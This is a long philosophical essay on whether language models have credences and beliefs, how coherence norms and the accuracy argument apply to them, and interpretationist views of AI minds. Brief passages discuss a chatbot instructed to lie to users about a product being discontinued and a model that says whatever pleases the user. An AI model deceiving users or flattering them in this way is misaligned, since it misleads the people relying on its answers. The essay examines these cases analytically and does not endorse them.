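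In *Why be rational?*, Kolodny (2005) argues that there is no general reason to comply with the requirements of rationality. He suggests that we feel pressure to be coherent because of what we believe about our reasons. A woman who notices that she believes both *p* and not-*p* presumably thinks that her evidence cannot support both, so she feels she should drop one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structural Rationality*, Kolodny is sceptical of the requirement to have consistent beliefs, but he accepts a requirement not to believe something while also believing that one's evidence does not support it.

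Worsnip distinguishes coherence from responsiveness to reasons, and one argument for this uses degrees of belief, or credences. As Kiesewetter and Worsnip present it, someone's evidence might permit a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in *p*, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 in not-*p*. If she has a credence of 0.61 in *p* and 0.40 in not-*p*, her evidence permits each credence, but the two are incoherent because they add up to 1.01 instead of 1. Those who want to explain incoherence in terms of reasons can reply that evidence never permits more than one credence in a proposition, or that vague evidence calls for a range of credences instead of an exact number.

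This dispute matters for language models. Hofweber and colleagues apply coherence norms to suitably post-trained models, but not yet norms for updating on evidence, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for such a model. If incoherence is wrong only because it guarantees a belief that the evidence does not support, these two claims are hard to reconcile, since a system with no evidence could not fail to respond to it. If coherence is a separate norm, both claims can be true. Kolodny's account is more demanding, because consistency would seem binding to a model only if the model had beliefs about its own reasons.

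Hofweber and colleagues derive the requirement of consistency from truth rather than from evidence. If a creature's beliefs contradict each other, at least one of them is false, even if the creature has no evidence. Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out that explanations of this type, on which attitudes are incoherent when they cannot all succeed, have difficulty with credences. A credence of 0.6 is neither true nor false, so its success needs some measure other than truth. The accuracy argument for probabilism supplies one.

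In *The Normativity of Rationality*, Kiesewetter argues that it is unclear what it means for a norm to apply if nobody has a reason to follow it. But the rules of chess determine whether a move is legal even when the player has no reason to play chess, and coherence could at least be a standard in that limited sense. That would be enough to call a model's beliefs incoherent, but not to say that the model ought to change them.

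### Consistency that nobody can check

Checking a large set of beliefs for consistency can require more computation than any machine could do. Suppose a set of beliefs combines 300 simple statements using "and", "or" and "not". The beliefs are consistent if some assignment of truth and falsehood to the statements makes every belief true. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments, a number with 91 digits. Good methods often find the answer without trying them all, but the problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Hofweber and colleagues mention this as an obstacle to testing training text for coherence, and it is equally an obstacle to testing the beliefs of a model or a person.

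Switching from beliefs to degrees of belief doesn't help. If someone is certain of every statement in a set, her degrees of belief are coherent only if the statements are consistent, so any general test for coherence would also test for consistency.

If rationality cannot require what no one can do, it cannot require full consistency. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that some philosophers therefore consider an inconsistency irrational only if the believer recognises it. They describe a similar limit on the requirement to believe what follows from one's beliefs. Every belief has infinitely many trivial consequences, and it would be pointless to fill one's mind with them, so perhaps one needs to believe only the consequences one cares about or has in mind.

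The restriction to recognised inconsistencies looks too lenient for language models. Suppose a chatbot tells one user that a medicine is safe in pregnancy and tells another that it is not. The conversations run separately and neither includes the other's answer, so the model could not recognise the contradiction. The restriction would therefore excuse nearly every contradiction between conversations. Yet we count a doctor as inconsistent if she gives contradictory advice on Monday and Tuesday, even if she never notices, provided that her underlying opinion has not changed.

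It seems better to separate a standard for beliefs from an instruction to the believer. A false belief about how many fish were in a lake a thousand years ago is defective, even though no one could now discover the error. Likewise, a set of beliefs with a deeply hidden inconsistency is defective. Whether the believer deserves criticism is a separate question that depends on how hard the inconsistency was to find. The charge of irrationality is strongest when the inconsistency is easy to find, as when someone believes both a proposition and its plain negation.

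### From the next word to a degree of belief

Coherence norms for credences apply to a language model only if it has credences. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, which is different from a belief about probability. Someone can be 99% confident that Paris is in France without having any opinion about the chance that it is. The probabilities that language models compute are for tokens, such as "yes" or "Paris", rather than propositions.

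Hofweber and colleagues connect the two with what they call the minimal assent connection. They begin with a simple proposal and correct it twice:

1. Give the model the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and take the probability of "yes" as its credence in *p*. This figure is too low, because the model might also agree by continuing with "yeah" or "indeed".
2. Add up the probabilities of all the answers that agree, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more". Call the total as(*p*), for assent. This is still too low, because some of the probability goes to answers that avoid the question, such as a statement that an AI model cannot discuss the topic.
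3. Add up the probabilities of all the answers that disagree, and call the total ds(*p*), for dissent. Then divide assent by assent plus dissent, which leaves out every other answer:

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

In practice, a researcher may approximate by counting only "yes" and "no". The researcher could instead instruct the model to give only those answers, but Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to, because the instruction changes the text the model is continuing and because they want a definition that works for any model.

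The ratio works for base models too, although they argue that base models generally have no beliefs. It therefore cannot show that a system believes anything. At most, it measures how strongly a system holds a belief, when we have other grounds for thinking that the system has beliefs.

#### Why the credences need not add up to one

After any one prompt, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, because the network's last step raises *e* to the power of each token's raw score and divides each result by the total for the whole vocabulary. But the model's credences in *p* and not-*p* come from separate questions. Each question has its own set of probabilities, and nothing in the arithmetic links the two sets.

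A model asked about *p* might assign a probability of 0.54 to assenting answers, 0.18 to dissenting ones, and the other 0.28 to answers that do neither. Its credence in *p* is then 0.54 / 0.72, or 0.75. Asked about not-*p*, the model might assign 0.30 to assent and 0.30 to dissent, so its credence in not-*p* is 0.50. Every next-token distribution must add up to one, but these two credences add up to 1.25, and according to probabilism they should add up to one.

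Hofweber and colleagues rightly use separate questions to measure a model's credence in *p* and in not-*p*. If the credence in not-*p* were instead taken from the first question, where dissent has a share of 0.25, every model would be coherent about negation by definition. A definition of credence has to allow for incoherence so that it can be detected.

### The accuracy argument

A credence of 0.75 cannot be true or false, so philosophers measure how close it comes to the truth. The ideal credence is 1 in a true proposition and 0 in a false one. The Brier score is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and its ideal, so a lower score is better. The table compares the model's credences with a coherent pair, 0.625 and 0.375.

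| Credence in *p* | Credence in not-*p* | Brier score if *p* is true | Brier score if *p* is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.313 | 0.813 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.781 |

If *p* is true, for example, the first pair scores 0.25² + 0.50², or about 0.313. The coherent pair does better whether *p* is true or false, so even without knowing anything about *p*, the model could know that its credences were less accurate than they could be.

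The same repair works for any credences in *p* and not-*p* that fail to add up to one. Let *e* be the amount by which their sum exceeds one, here 0.25, and subtract half of *e* from each. The Brier score then falls by *e*²/2, here about 0.031, whichever proposition is true. (If the sum falls short of one, *e* is negative, and the repair raises both credences.)

Joyce proved a much more general result in 1998, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. He set out conditions that a measure of inaccuracy should meet. He then showed that, on any such measure, credences that violate the axioms of probability always have an alternative that obeys the axioms and is more accurate in every possible case. Later theorems add that credences that obey the axioms have no alternative that is more accurate in every possible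 case. Probabilism follows if we add the premise that it is irrational to hold credences when others are sure to be more accurate. Hofweber and colleagues apply the argument to any model that has truth as its goal.

#### What the argument assumes

The coherent pair's advantage depends on how we measure inaccuracy. If we add up the plain distances from the truth without squaring them, the model's pair and the coherent pair both score 0.75 if *p* is true and 1.25 if it is false. Defenders of probabilism therefore need a reason to reject the plain distance. They usually argue that a good measure should be *strictly proper*, meaning that anyone whose credences obey the axioms should expect those credences to score better than any others. The Brier score has this property. Under the plain distance, someone who is 70% confident of rain would expect to score best by becoming certain of it.

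This creates a problem for extending the argument to language models. When developers mark a model's sampled answers only right or wrong, a model that says "yes" with probability *q* gets an average reward of *q* if "yes" is correct and 1 − *q* if it is not. The average reward is one minus the absolute distance between *q* and the truth value (1 or 0), so it does not favour the coherent pair in the example. If a state's standard comes from what training selected, this marking provides truth as a standard but not a strictly proper measure of closeness to it. Base models are usually trained with a strictly proper measure, but it scores the probabilities of tokens, not propositions. Developers could also score a model's stated confidence with the Brier rule, and the argument would then fit their training much better.

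The argument may also conflict with evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Easwaran and Fitelson in which someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Her credence is 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Other credences would be more accurate however the coin lands, but on the Brier score, all of them would require her to abandon the 0.7 credence in heads that her evidence establishes. She could make her credences coherent by keeping 0.7 in heads and lowering her credence in tails to 0.3, but this would make her less accurate if the coin lands tails.

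I would be too quick to conclude from this that her original credences were rational.

The case shows that the accuracy argument can reveal a fault without showing how to correct it, and that the correction has to be based on evidence.

A further assumption is that a believer's credences do not affect the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mind-reader who controls whether *p* is true and ensures that one particular incoherent pair of credences turns out accurate and all others turn out badly. Something similar could happen when a user asks a model to predict its own later answers, because the state behind the prediction may also influence those answers. The assumption is harmless for questions about history or chemistry.

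An older argument for probabilism uses bets. If the model used its credences as prices, it would pay 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if *p* is true and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if *p* is false. It would spend $1.25 and get back exactly one dollar. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes bounded Dutch books as a training objective for language models. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report a common complaint that such a loss only reveals the irrationality and does not explain it, since hardly anyone will face the bets. The accuracy argument avoids this complaint because it does not involve money.

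### Whether the ratio measures confidence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that language models have credences but think the evidence is inconclusive. They also doubt that current methods could measure such credences. One method they examine, a "normalised bridge principle", divides the probability of affirmative answers by the combined probability of affirmative and negative answers. For one-word answers, this is the same ratio as the minimal assent connection.

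Their main objection is that the ratio ignores answers such as "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which, unlike a word such as "triangle", are clearly relevant to whether the model believes *p*. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.80 to "probably not", 0.10 to "yes" and 0.05 to "no". The ratio gives the model a credence of about 0.67 in *p*, even though its most likely answer by far is that *p* is probably false.

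Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged answers so that they can ask whether a model's hedges match its confidence, which would be impossible if the hedges helped to determine that confidence. This is a good reason to keep the two apart, but it does not make 0.67 a believable figure in the example. Counting the hedges is also difficult, because, as Keeling and Street point out, "probably" expresses one degree of confidence while the model assigns a different probability to the word itself. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". The ratio is most trustworthy when plain answers take up nearly all the probability.

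*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses an explicit mapping from phrases to the states of the world they describe to bridge the gap between words and facts. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the balance of "yes" and "no" for a more modest purpose. It decides whether two answers to a question mean the same thing, counting a "yes" share of one half or more as agreement. A measure can be good enough for that kind of decision without giving an exact degree of belief.

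#### Settings and training

Users can also change the probabilities without changing the model's weights. A setting called temperature divides the raw scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Lowering it exaggerates the differences between tokens, and raising it does the reverse. If "yes" and "no" are the only plain answers, the example model's credence of 0.75 in *p* corresponds to odds of three to one. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds to nine to one, which raises the credence to 0.90. The credence in not-*p* stays at 0.50, because squaring even odds leaves them even. The sum therefore rises from 1.25 to 1.40, which makes the model look more incoherent.

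Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the natural choice. That choice is not arbitrary, but the resulting probability might still not be a credence. Suppose a model has an internal state that amounts to 60% confidence in *p*, and training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The model is right with probability 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) if it says "yes" 60% of the time, and 0.60 if it always says "yes". Training will therefore push the probability of "yes" towards one while the internal confidence stays at 60%.

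#### Wording

Two wordings of the same question can produce different probabilities. Keeling and Street give the example of asking whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* and whether it is true that he did. The minimal assent connection uses one standard question, but they see no reason to favour one wording over another with the same meaning.

Wording matters especially for tests of coherence, because a question about not-*p* always differs in wording from a question about *p*. If a model's probabilities for *p* and not-*p* add up to 1.25, the excess of 0.25 might come from how the model handles the word "not" and have little to do with its confidence in the facts. Before calling the model incoherent, a researcher should check that the excess is larger than the variation in the model's probability for *p* when the question about *p* is worded in several ways.

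One could average the credences over many wordings, but Keeling and Street say that this would need its own justification. Averaging can also hide incoherence. If the credences in a claim and its negation are 0.75 and 0.50 under one wording, and 0.45 and 0.30 under another, the averages are 0.60 and 0.40, which add up to one although neither original pair does.

Alternatively, one could accept that the model's confidence really varies with the wording and count this as a failure of rationality. People's judgements depend on wording too, and we still think they have beliefs. This reply is reasonable for small differences. But if the probability a model gives changes from 0.9 to 0.1 whenever someone rephrases the question, the model may have no single degree of belief to criticise.

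#### Answers that go against belief

A model might also answer contrary to what it believes. Hofweber and colleagues say that their definition covers only *revealed* belief, the belief that shows in answers to questions, and that it fails for a model that has learned to lie. A company might, for example, instruct its chatbot to deny that a product will be discontinued. If the chatbot then gives nearly all the probability to "no", the ratio assigns it a credence close to zero that the product will be discontinued, even if its internal states represent that it will be. The chatbot may also answer the negated question to match, so coherent credences don't show that a model believes its answers.

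Comparing a model's answers with its other behaviour is a partial check. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a hidden degree of belief from many of a model's responses about each case, and tests how well a single stated probability can replace it. For the best models, the stated probability had over 90% of the inferred belief's power to predict the other responses. For weak models, it did significantly worse, and the inferred belief itself was much less coherently related to their behaviour.

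This is some evidence that models' reports of confidence are not just noise. Keeling and Street object that a model draws each report by chance from many it could have given, but this matters little if the likely reports are close together and predict what the model does elsewhere. However, the result concerns probabilities that models state in words, and does not show that the ratio of "yes" to "no" would work as well. Comparing reports with behavior also would not expose a model that lied in the same way in everything it said and did. The chatbot in the example would be easier to catch if it left the product out when a manager asked it to plan next year's stock.

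## Beliefs ascribed on the evidence of behaviour

A manager's chatbot denies that a product will be discontinued but leaves it out of next year's stock plan. She may conclude that the chatbot believes the product is on its way out, although she knows nothing about its internal states. Some philosophers, called interpretationists, think she only needs to know how it behaves. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe this view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. How the system came to behave as it does makes no difference, so a network that matched a trained chatbot by accident would have the same beliefs as the chatbot.

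### Why an interpreter has to assume some rationality

Donald Davidson asked how someone could understand a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter doesn't know what the speaker's words mean or what he believes, and she needs to know one to work out the other. If he utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, she can take it to mean that it is raining only if she assumes that he usually notices rain and says what he thinks. Davidson concluded that she has to treat him as mostly right and mostly consistent, and that a creature nobody could interpret in this way would have no beliefs.

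David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a person and asked which beliefs and desires fit those facts best. He required, among other things, that the person's actions make sense given those beliefs and desires, and that the person believe roughly what his evidence supports. Daniel Dennett emphasised prediction. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it wants to win and ask which move would be sensible. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's claim that anything whose behaviour we can predict well in this way "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

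All three need to assume some rationality because a belief predicts nothing by itself. If a woman believes that it is raining, we expect her to take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and tends to do what her beliefs and desires recommend. Without that last assumption, she might just as well leave the umbrella at home, and her behaviour would be no evidence of what she believes. This leads to a conclusion about what can be irrational:

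1. A system has beliefs only if ascribing beliefs and desires to it explains its behaviour well.
2. Such ascriptions explain behaviour only if the system mostly acts and reasons as those beliefs and desires would make sensible.
3. So a system whose behaviour fits no such pattern has no beliefs.
4. Norms of belief apply only to things that have beliefs.
5. So, as far as norms of belief are concerned, such a system is arational.

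There is therefore a limit to how irrational anything can be. We can say that a woman has contradictory beliefs about her dental appointment because the rest of what she says and does makes sense. If none of it did, we could not tell which beliefs were in conflict.

If we ascribe beliefs to a language model on the evidence of its behaviour, becoming less consistent makes it more irrational only up to a point, after which it isn't irrational at all. Suppose we ask a chatbot in twenty different wordings whether a bridge is older than the castle next to it. If it says yes eighteen times and no twice, we can ascribe a belief to it and criticise the two lapses. If its answers split evenly and nothing else it writes favours either side, it has no belief about the bridge to contradict. It may be unsure and guessing, which isn't irrational either.

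Critics usually reject step 1. Representationalists, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe them, think that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. On this view, a machine could seemingly store thousands of beliefs that conflict at random. But a belief's role includes guiding behaviour together with desires, and Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that a state counts as a belief unless it does this stably across prompts. Representationalists may therefore have to accept some limit on such conflict too, though a looser one.

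### What counts as a good explanation

People can explain almost anything by ascribing a desire to it, so interpretationists need a standard for good explanations. Lederman and Mahowald require an explanation to predict accurately, to apply in a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently, and to yield predictions that are easy to work out. "The apple fell because it wanted to" is easy to apply, but we can't tell when an apple wants to fall except by watching it fall. If a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will go to a café, won't want more after three cups, and may want some again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when she will want coffee.

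These criteria exclude some programs that fool people. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, produced canned replies by simple rules. Lederman and Mahowald say that someone who ascribed beliefs to ELIZA after talking to it for an hour would be wrong, because describing it as a lookup table better predicts its replies, including its mistakes.

No simple mechanism explains how a modern language model behaves. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may write that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. One could in principle derive this output from the weights, but it is much easier to explain it by saying that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. Ascribing a belief can be useful even when the model makes something up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge.

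Lederman and Mahowald add that if the model's further answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, the belief would no longer explain them. If its answers were that inconsistent on every subject, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

### New names and the library view

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues regard language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. A library can pass on what people have written without believing any of it. If a language model works the same way, its text can have meaning only second-hand. Lederman and Mahowald compare such text to a photocopy of a biography. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy refers to the poet because a causal chain connects it to an author who used the name for him. It would still refer to him if the page had blown into the copier by accident.

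The library view can explain how language models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that swaps names, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but still meaningful, because its words come from human text and the program preserves the way they fit together. A language model could do something similar on a larger scale.

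New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a name for that person, and give facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although no training text used it for him. In a stronger case, a model would draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts, and use those names to describe it. No earlier text could have named the parts, because they didn't exist yet.

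On a standard theory, which Lederman and Mahowald take from Saul Kripke, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular thing. If a model does the same, it has intentions, and it isn't just a library. A defender of the library view could answer that the intention belongs to a person, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rated the model's answers.** They conjecture that models without this training can invent names just as well.
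- **The developers.** Two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probabilities of sentences. It would be odd if the names had meaning only in the chatbot's text.
- **The user.** A random process could happen to produce the same prompt, and the model's answer would seem just as meaningful.
- **The reader.** If a frog croaked something like "rain" only on nights before wet weather, English speakers could learn from it, but the frog would not have used an English word.

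I doubt that new names require beliefs in every case.

A geometry program can label the corners of a new triangle A, B and C, and print that AB is longer than BC. The labels refer to points nobody had named, and the programmers' intentions seem enough to explain this. The case of the two teams is meant to rule out this explanation for language models, but it depends on an intuition about which text is meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the view that the new names don't refer to anything, and claim only that the examples provide some evidence that models have attitudes. Even if models do have attitudes, one successful naming is little evidence of how well a model's beliefs fit together.

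### From one answer to a whole network of attitudes

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from what most users would say, that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when they ask it for the capital of France. They add that anything that reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. They also hold that answering is an action, that anything that acts has intentions, and that anything with intentions has goals. On their view, anything that can choose actions to reach its goals and choose answers to suit questions can reason. They conclude that ChatGPT has a whole network of attitudes, much as people do.

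Cappelen and Dever treat answering questions as evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in. They compare it to finding Jones beside a corpse with a knife in his hand, which is evidence that he is the murderer. Jones could be innocent, but that mere possibility doesn't weaken the evidence. Likewise, they say, the mere possibility of a mindless system that behaves just like us doesn't undermine the evidence that ChatGPT has a mind.

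The argument depends heavily on the opening observation. Cappelen and Dever defend it by pointing out that people are rarely wrong about which things have minds, and they estimate our success rate at well over 99%. But people achieved this in a world where nothing without a mind could hold a long conversation. Developers train language models on human text, so the models reproduce the signs by which we recognise a speaker. Our past success is therefore weaker evidence that we judge language models correctly than it would be for an unfamiliar animal.

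#### How badly a system can do

Cappelen and Dever accept that a system could perform too badly to have beliefs. If someone is asked for the capital of Missouri and says "St. Louis", they have made a mistake, but if they say "Only on Tuesdays", we start to doubt that they understood the question. ChatGPT 3.5 once gave a record time for crossing the English Channel on foot and named the man who set it. When Cappelen and Dever then asked whether such a crossing was possible, it said no. They also discuss a test in which an early GPT model produced workable plans for 1% of a set of simple block-stacking puzzles, compared with 78% for people.

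They reply that any minimum standard has to be low enough for an eight-year-old child to meet. Children contradict themselves and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. The failures may also have explanations. The question about the Channel presupposed that someone had walked across it, and a model with a strong urge to do as it is asked might invent an answer. As for the block puzzles, the model may have been able to plan but unable to remember where each block was. (The 1% figure also says little about current models. Cappelen and Dever had already found a later version substantially better at simple puzzles.)

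They also suggest that normal conditions for a language model may differ from ours. People see the hollow inside of a mask as a face that sticks out, because human vision developed among objects that mostly do. We do not infer that people cannot see. This is a fair point, but it needs independent evidence about which conditions are normal for a model. Otherwise, a defender could call the conditions abnormal whenever the model failed.

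On Davidson's view, a hopelessly incoherent system cannot have beliefs, whereas Cappelen and Dever treat incoherence only as evidence against beliefs. Since evidence can mislead, such a system might have beliefs that nobody had any reason to ascribe to it. Their argument therefore does not establish a strict limit on how irrational a system with beliefs can be.

### Quasi-beliefs

Many people accept that it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a language model but doubt that the beliefs are real. To set this doubt aside, Chalmers introduces the term *quasi-belief* in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable, by a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes *p*. Interpretationists offer this condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term, so someone who thinks that real belief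 requires more can still agree that models have quasi-beliefs.

Chalmers thinks a model can have quasi-beliefs even if its behaviour is unstable or unhumanlike. A core of consistency is enough to ascribe many of them, although the model may lack them where its answers are too inconsistent. A chatbot could therefore have quasi-beliefs about European capitals but none about how many words it has just written. The limit on irrationality then applies to each subject separately, so a single model could be rational about some subjects, irrational about others and arational about the rest.

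Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA could also be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, even though the difference between ELIZA and a language model does not feel like one of degree. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, similarly argues that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely. Lederman and Mahowald's criteria partly answer this worry, since a lookup table explains ELIZA's behaviour better than a desire does. But they don't answer someone who thinks no pattern of behaviour, however rich, is enough for belief.

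Congdon also thinks that philosophers must eventually determine whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. The difference hardly matters for predicting what a model will do, but it matters more for judging whether the model is irrational. Although quasi-beliefs can be inconsistent, Chalmers's definition was not meant to settle whether norms of belief apply to them.

### Unstable answers

Small changes in a prompt can make a language model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. Goldstein and Levinstein say this instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires, but they suggest two replies.

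One is that each session with a model produces a separate agent. A model that writes poems on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday would then be two agents, each with steady aims. This makes the behaviour easier to interpret, but it also removes most of the contradictions that critics complain about, because two agents who disagree are not incoherent. (Whether a session is the right thing to count as an agent is a separate issue.)

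The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says whatever serves it. Its changing answers would then be a sign that it lies, not that it lacks beliefs. But "it wanted to please the user" could end up only redescribing the behaviour, as "the apple wanted to fall" does. To give the explanation predictive power, a researcher would have to find out what each user wanted to hear and use that to predict the model's answers before seeing them.

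Instability is hard to distinguish from strategy in experiments with games. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study by Mei and colleagues in which models played the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. A GPT-3 version of ChatGPT offered more after playing the responder, whereas a GPT-4 version's offers stayed the same. Goldstein and Levinstein take such results to suggest that models can use game theory. But a model that was merely sensitive to earlier text might also change its offers. A researcher could distinguish the two by rewording the instructions without changing the game and checking whether the model's strategy stays the same.

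Programs that use language models to carry out long tasks provide better evidence. A coding agent can break a job into parts, write a plan, edit several files, run tests and revise the plan when the tests fail. It is natural to say that it believes the error is in a certain file and wants to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether such agents have beliefs and desires, because users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agents' behaviour may come from a mix of competing influences.

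The lack of memory seems the weakest of these reasons. A person who forgot everything each night would still have beliefs during the day. It also doesn't matter much that someone else set the goal, since employees work towards goals they didn't choose. The possible patchwork is a more serious problem, because an interpreter has to find desires that fit together well enough to predict what the agent will do.

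### Strange behaviour in other cultures

Anthropologists faced a similar problem of interpretation long before language models existed. E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande of central Africa believed witchcraft passed from father to son. This seems to imply that if one man was a witch, all the men in his clan were too, but the Azande did not draw that conclusion. Peter Winch argued against calling them irrational for this. He said that they were not trying to construct a theory of witchcraft, and that a European who pressed them on the contradiction had misunderstood what the beliefs were for.

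Browning and Theunissen recommend approaches that social scientists developed for cases like this. A pluralist allows that strange acts can have different kinds of explanation. Some acts turn out to be sensible once we know more, some are irrational, and some need an explanation that doesn't mention reasons. A pragmatist chooses among these explanations partly by what they help us do.

A practical way to choose between explanations of a language model's mistake is to see which correction works. Cappelen and Dever gave ChatGPT the puzzle about ferrying a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river, but said that the boat could hold everything. It gave the usual solution with several crossings. When they told it to read carefully and not assume that the puzzle was familiar, it put everything in the boat at once. A reminder fixed the mistake, which fits describing the model as careless. If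 a chatbot keeps miscounting the letters in a word despite such reminders, but succeeds once we put spaces between the letters, the way its text is divided into tokens is the more useful explanation.

Lederman and Mahowald similarly combine explanations by belief with mechanical ones. We explain a person's shivering or slips of the tongue by biology without denying that she has beliefs, and we can explain some of a model's errors by its training data in the same way. But beliefs must still explain enough of the model's behaviour. If we explain every failure mechanically and count every success as evidence of belief, nothing the model does can count as irrational.

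On a pragmatic approach, whether a model broke a norm also depends partly on the purpose of the judgement. An engineer repairing the model may need to know about its tokens, while a user deciding whether to trust its advice may do better to treat a mistake as carelessness. Both explanations can be useful, so there may be no single answer.

### Which models fit the pattern

Interpretationism supports the claim that any language model is subject to norms of belief if ascribing beliefs to it explains its behaviour well, but not the claim that every language model has beliefs. A network trained for only a few minutes is a language model, because it already assigns probabilities to the next token, but it writes strings of common words that fit no beliefs. Nor does one chatbot's incoherence show that all language models are arational, since another model may behave much more consistently.

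The other arguments in this section are also limited in scope. The argument from new names applies only to models that can use such names successfully. Cappelen and Dever mainly discuss transformers trained on human feedback, and say their conclusions might differ for other AI systems. Browning and Theunissen's approach is best suited to judging particular behaviours, so it may lead to different verdicts on two mistakes by the same model.

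Base models are a harder case because they can write in many voices. A base model might continue a flat-earth pamphlet and an astronomy textbook equally well. In the pamphlet it writes that ships vanish at the horizon because our eyesight is too weak to follow them, and in the textbook that the hull disappears before the mast because the sea curves. An interpreter could describe this behaviour in at least three ways.

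If an interpreter treats every sentence a model writes as the model's own opinion, the model contradicts itself about the shape of the Earth and every other subject on which its documents disagree. No belief about these subjects would then predict what the model writes next, so it would be arational about them.

The interpreter could instead ascribe different beliefs to the model in each document. While it continues the flat-earth pamphlet, we can predict that it will say that photographs from space are fake. Chalmers could accept this for quasi-beliefs, because he thinks the quasi-agents we talk to are tied to particular conversations. Each set of beliefs would be coherent, though the flat-earth set would be badly wrong.

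The interpreter could instead ascribe beliefs about the documents, namely that a flat-earther wrote the pamphlet and an astronomer wrote the textbook, along with a desire to continue each as its author would. This covers both documents with one consistent set of beliefs. But the desire never changes, and the model has only one kind of action, so this description might add little to saying that the model predicts text.

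Ascribing a belief to the model would add more if the belief explained the model's mistakes. Suppose the interpreter gives the model a parody of a flat-earth pamphlet, and the model continues the text in earnest, drops the jokes, and adds a list of serious flat-earth books. A single false belief, that the author was sincere, would predict all of these errors.

The model's behaviour may fit the second and third descriptions equally well. Davidson accepted that different interpretations can fit all the evidence, but these two differ on whether the model has any false beliefs about the Earth. On either description, being able to continue both documents doesn't by itself make the model incoherent. Hofweber and colleagues would reach the same conclusion by exempting base models from coherence norms, whereas an interpretationist can apply the norms to this base model and find that it meets them.

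## Reasoning and changing one's mind

Suppose the base model that took a parody for a sincere flat-earth pamphlet reaches a last line wishing readers a happy April Fools' Day. A human reader would change her mind about the author. If the model stops listing flat-earth books and writes a joke instead, it may have drawn a conclusion from what it read, or the words "April Fools" may just have made jokes more probable, as damp makes mould more probable. Norms of reasoning apply only if the model drew a conclusion, because otherwise there is no reasoning to assess.

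### What makes a step an inference

One thought can cause another without any reasoning. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) imagine a psychology experiment that leaves someone thinking of the sun's eventual explosion whenever he thinks that Donald Trump is president. He has not inferred anything from Trump's presidency, so there is no inference to criticise.

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes an ordinary case of reasoning in which a man wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. He concludes that the streets are wet. According to Boghossian's *taking condition*, this is an inference only if the man takes his premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. The condition explains how an inference can be bad, since someone can be wrong that his premises support his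 conclusion.

A language model would meet Boghossian's taking condition only if it had beliefs, took some of them to support others, and reached its conclusions for that reason. Writing "therefore" is not enough, since a model could have learned from its training text that the word often follows two premises. Millière and Buckner point out that on accounts this demanding, a system without attitudes such as beliefs cannot reason. So if base models generally have no beliefs, as Hofweber and colleagues argue, they generally draw no inferences in Boghossian's sense, even when their answers are good.

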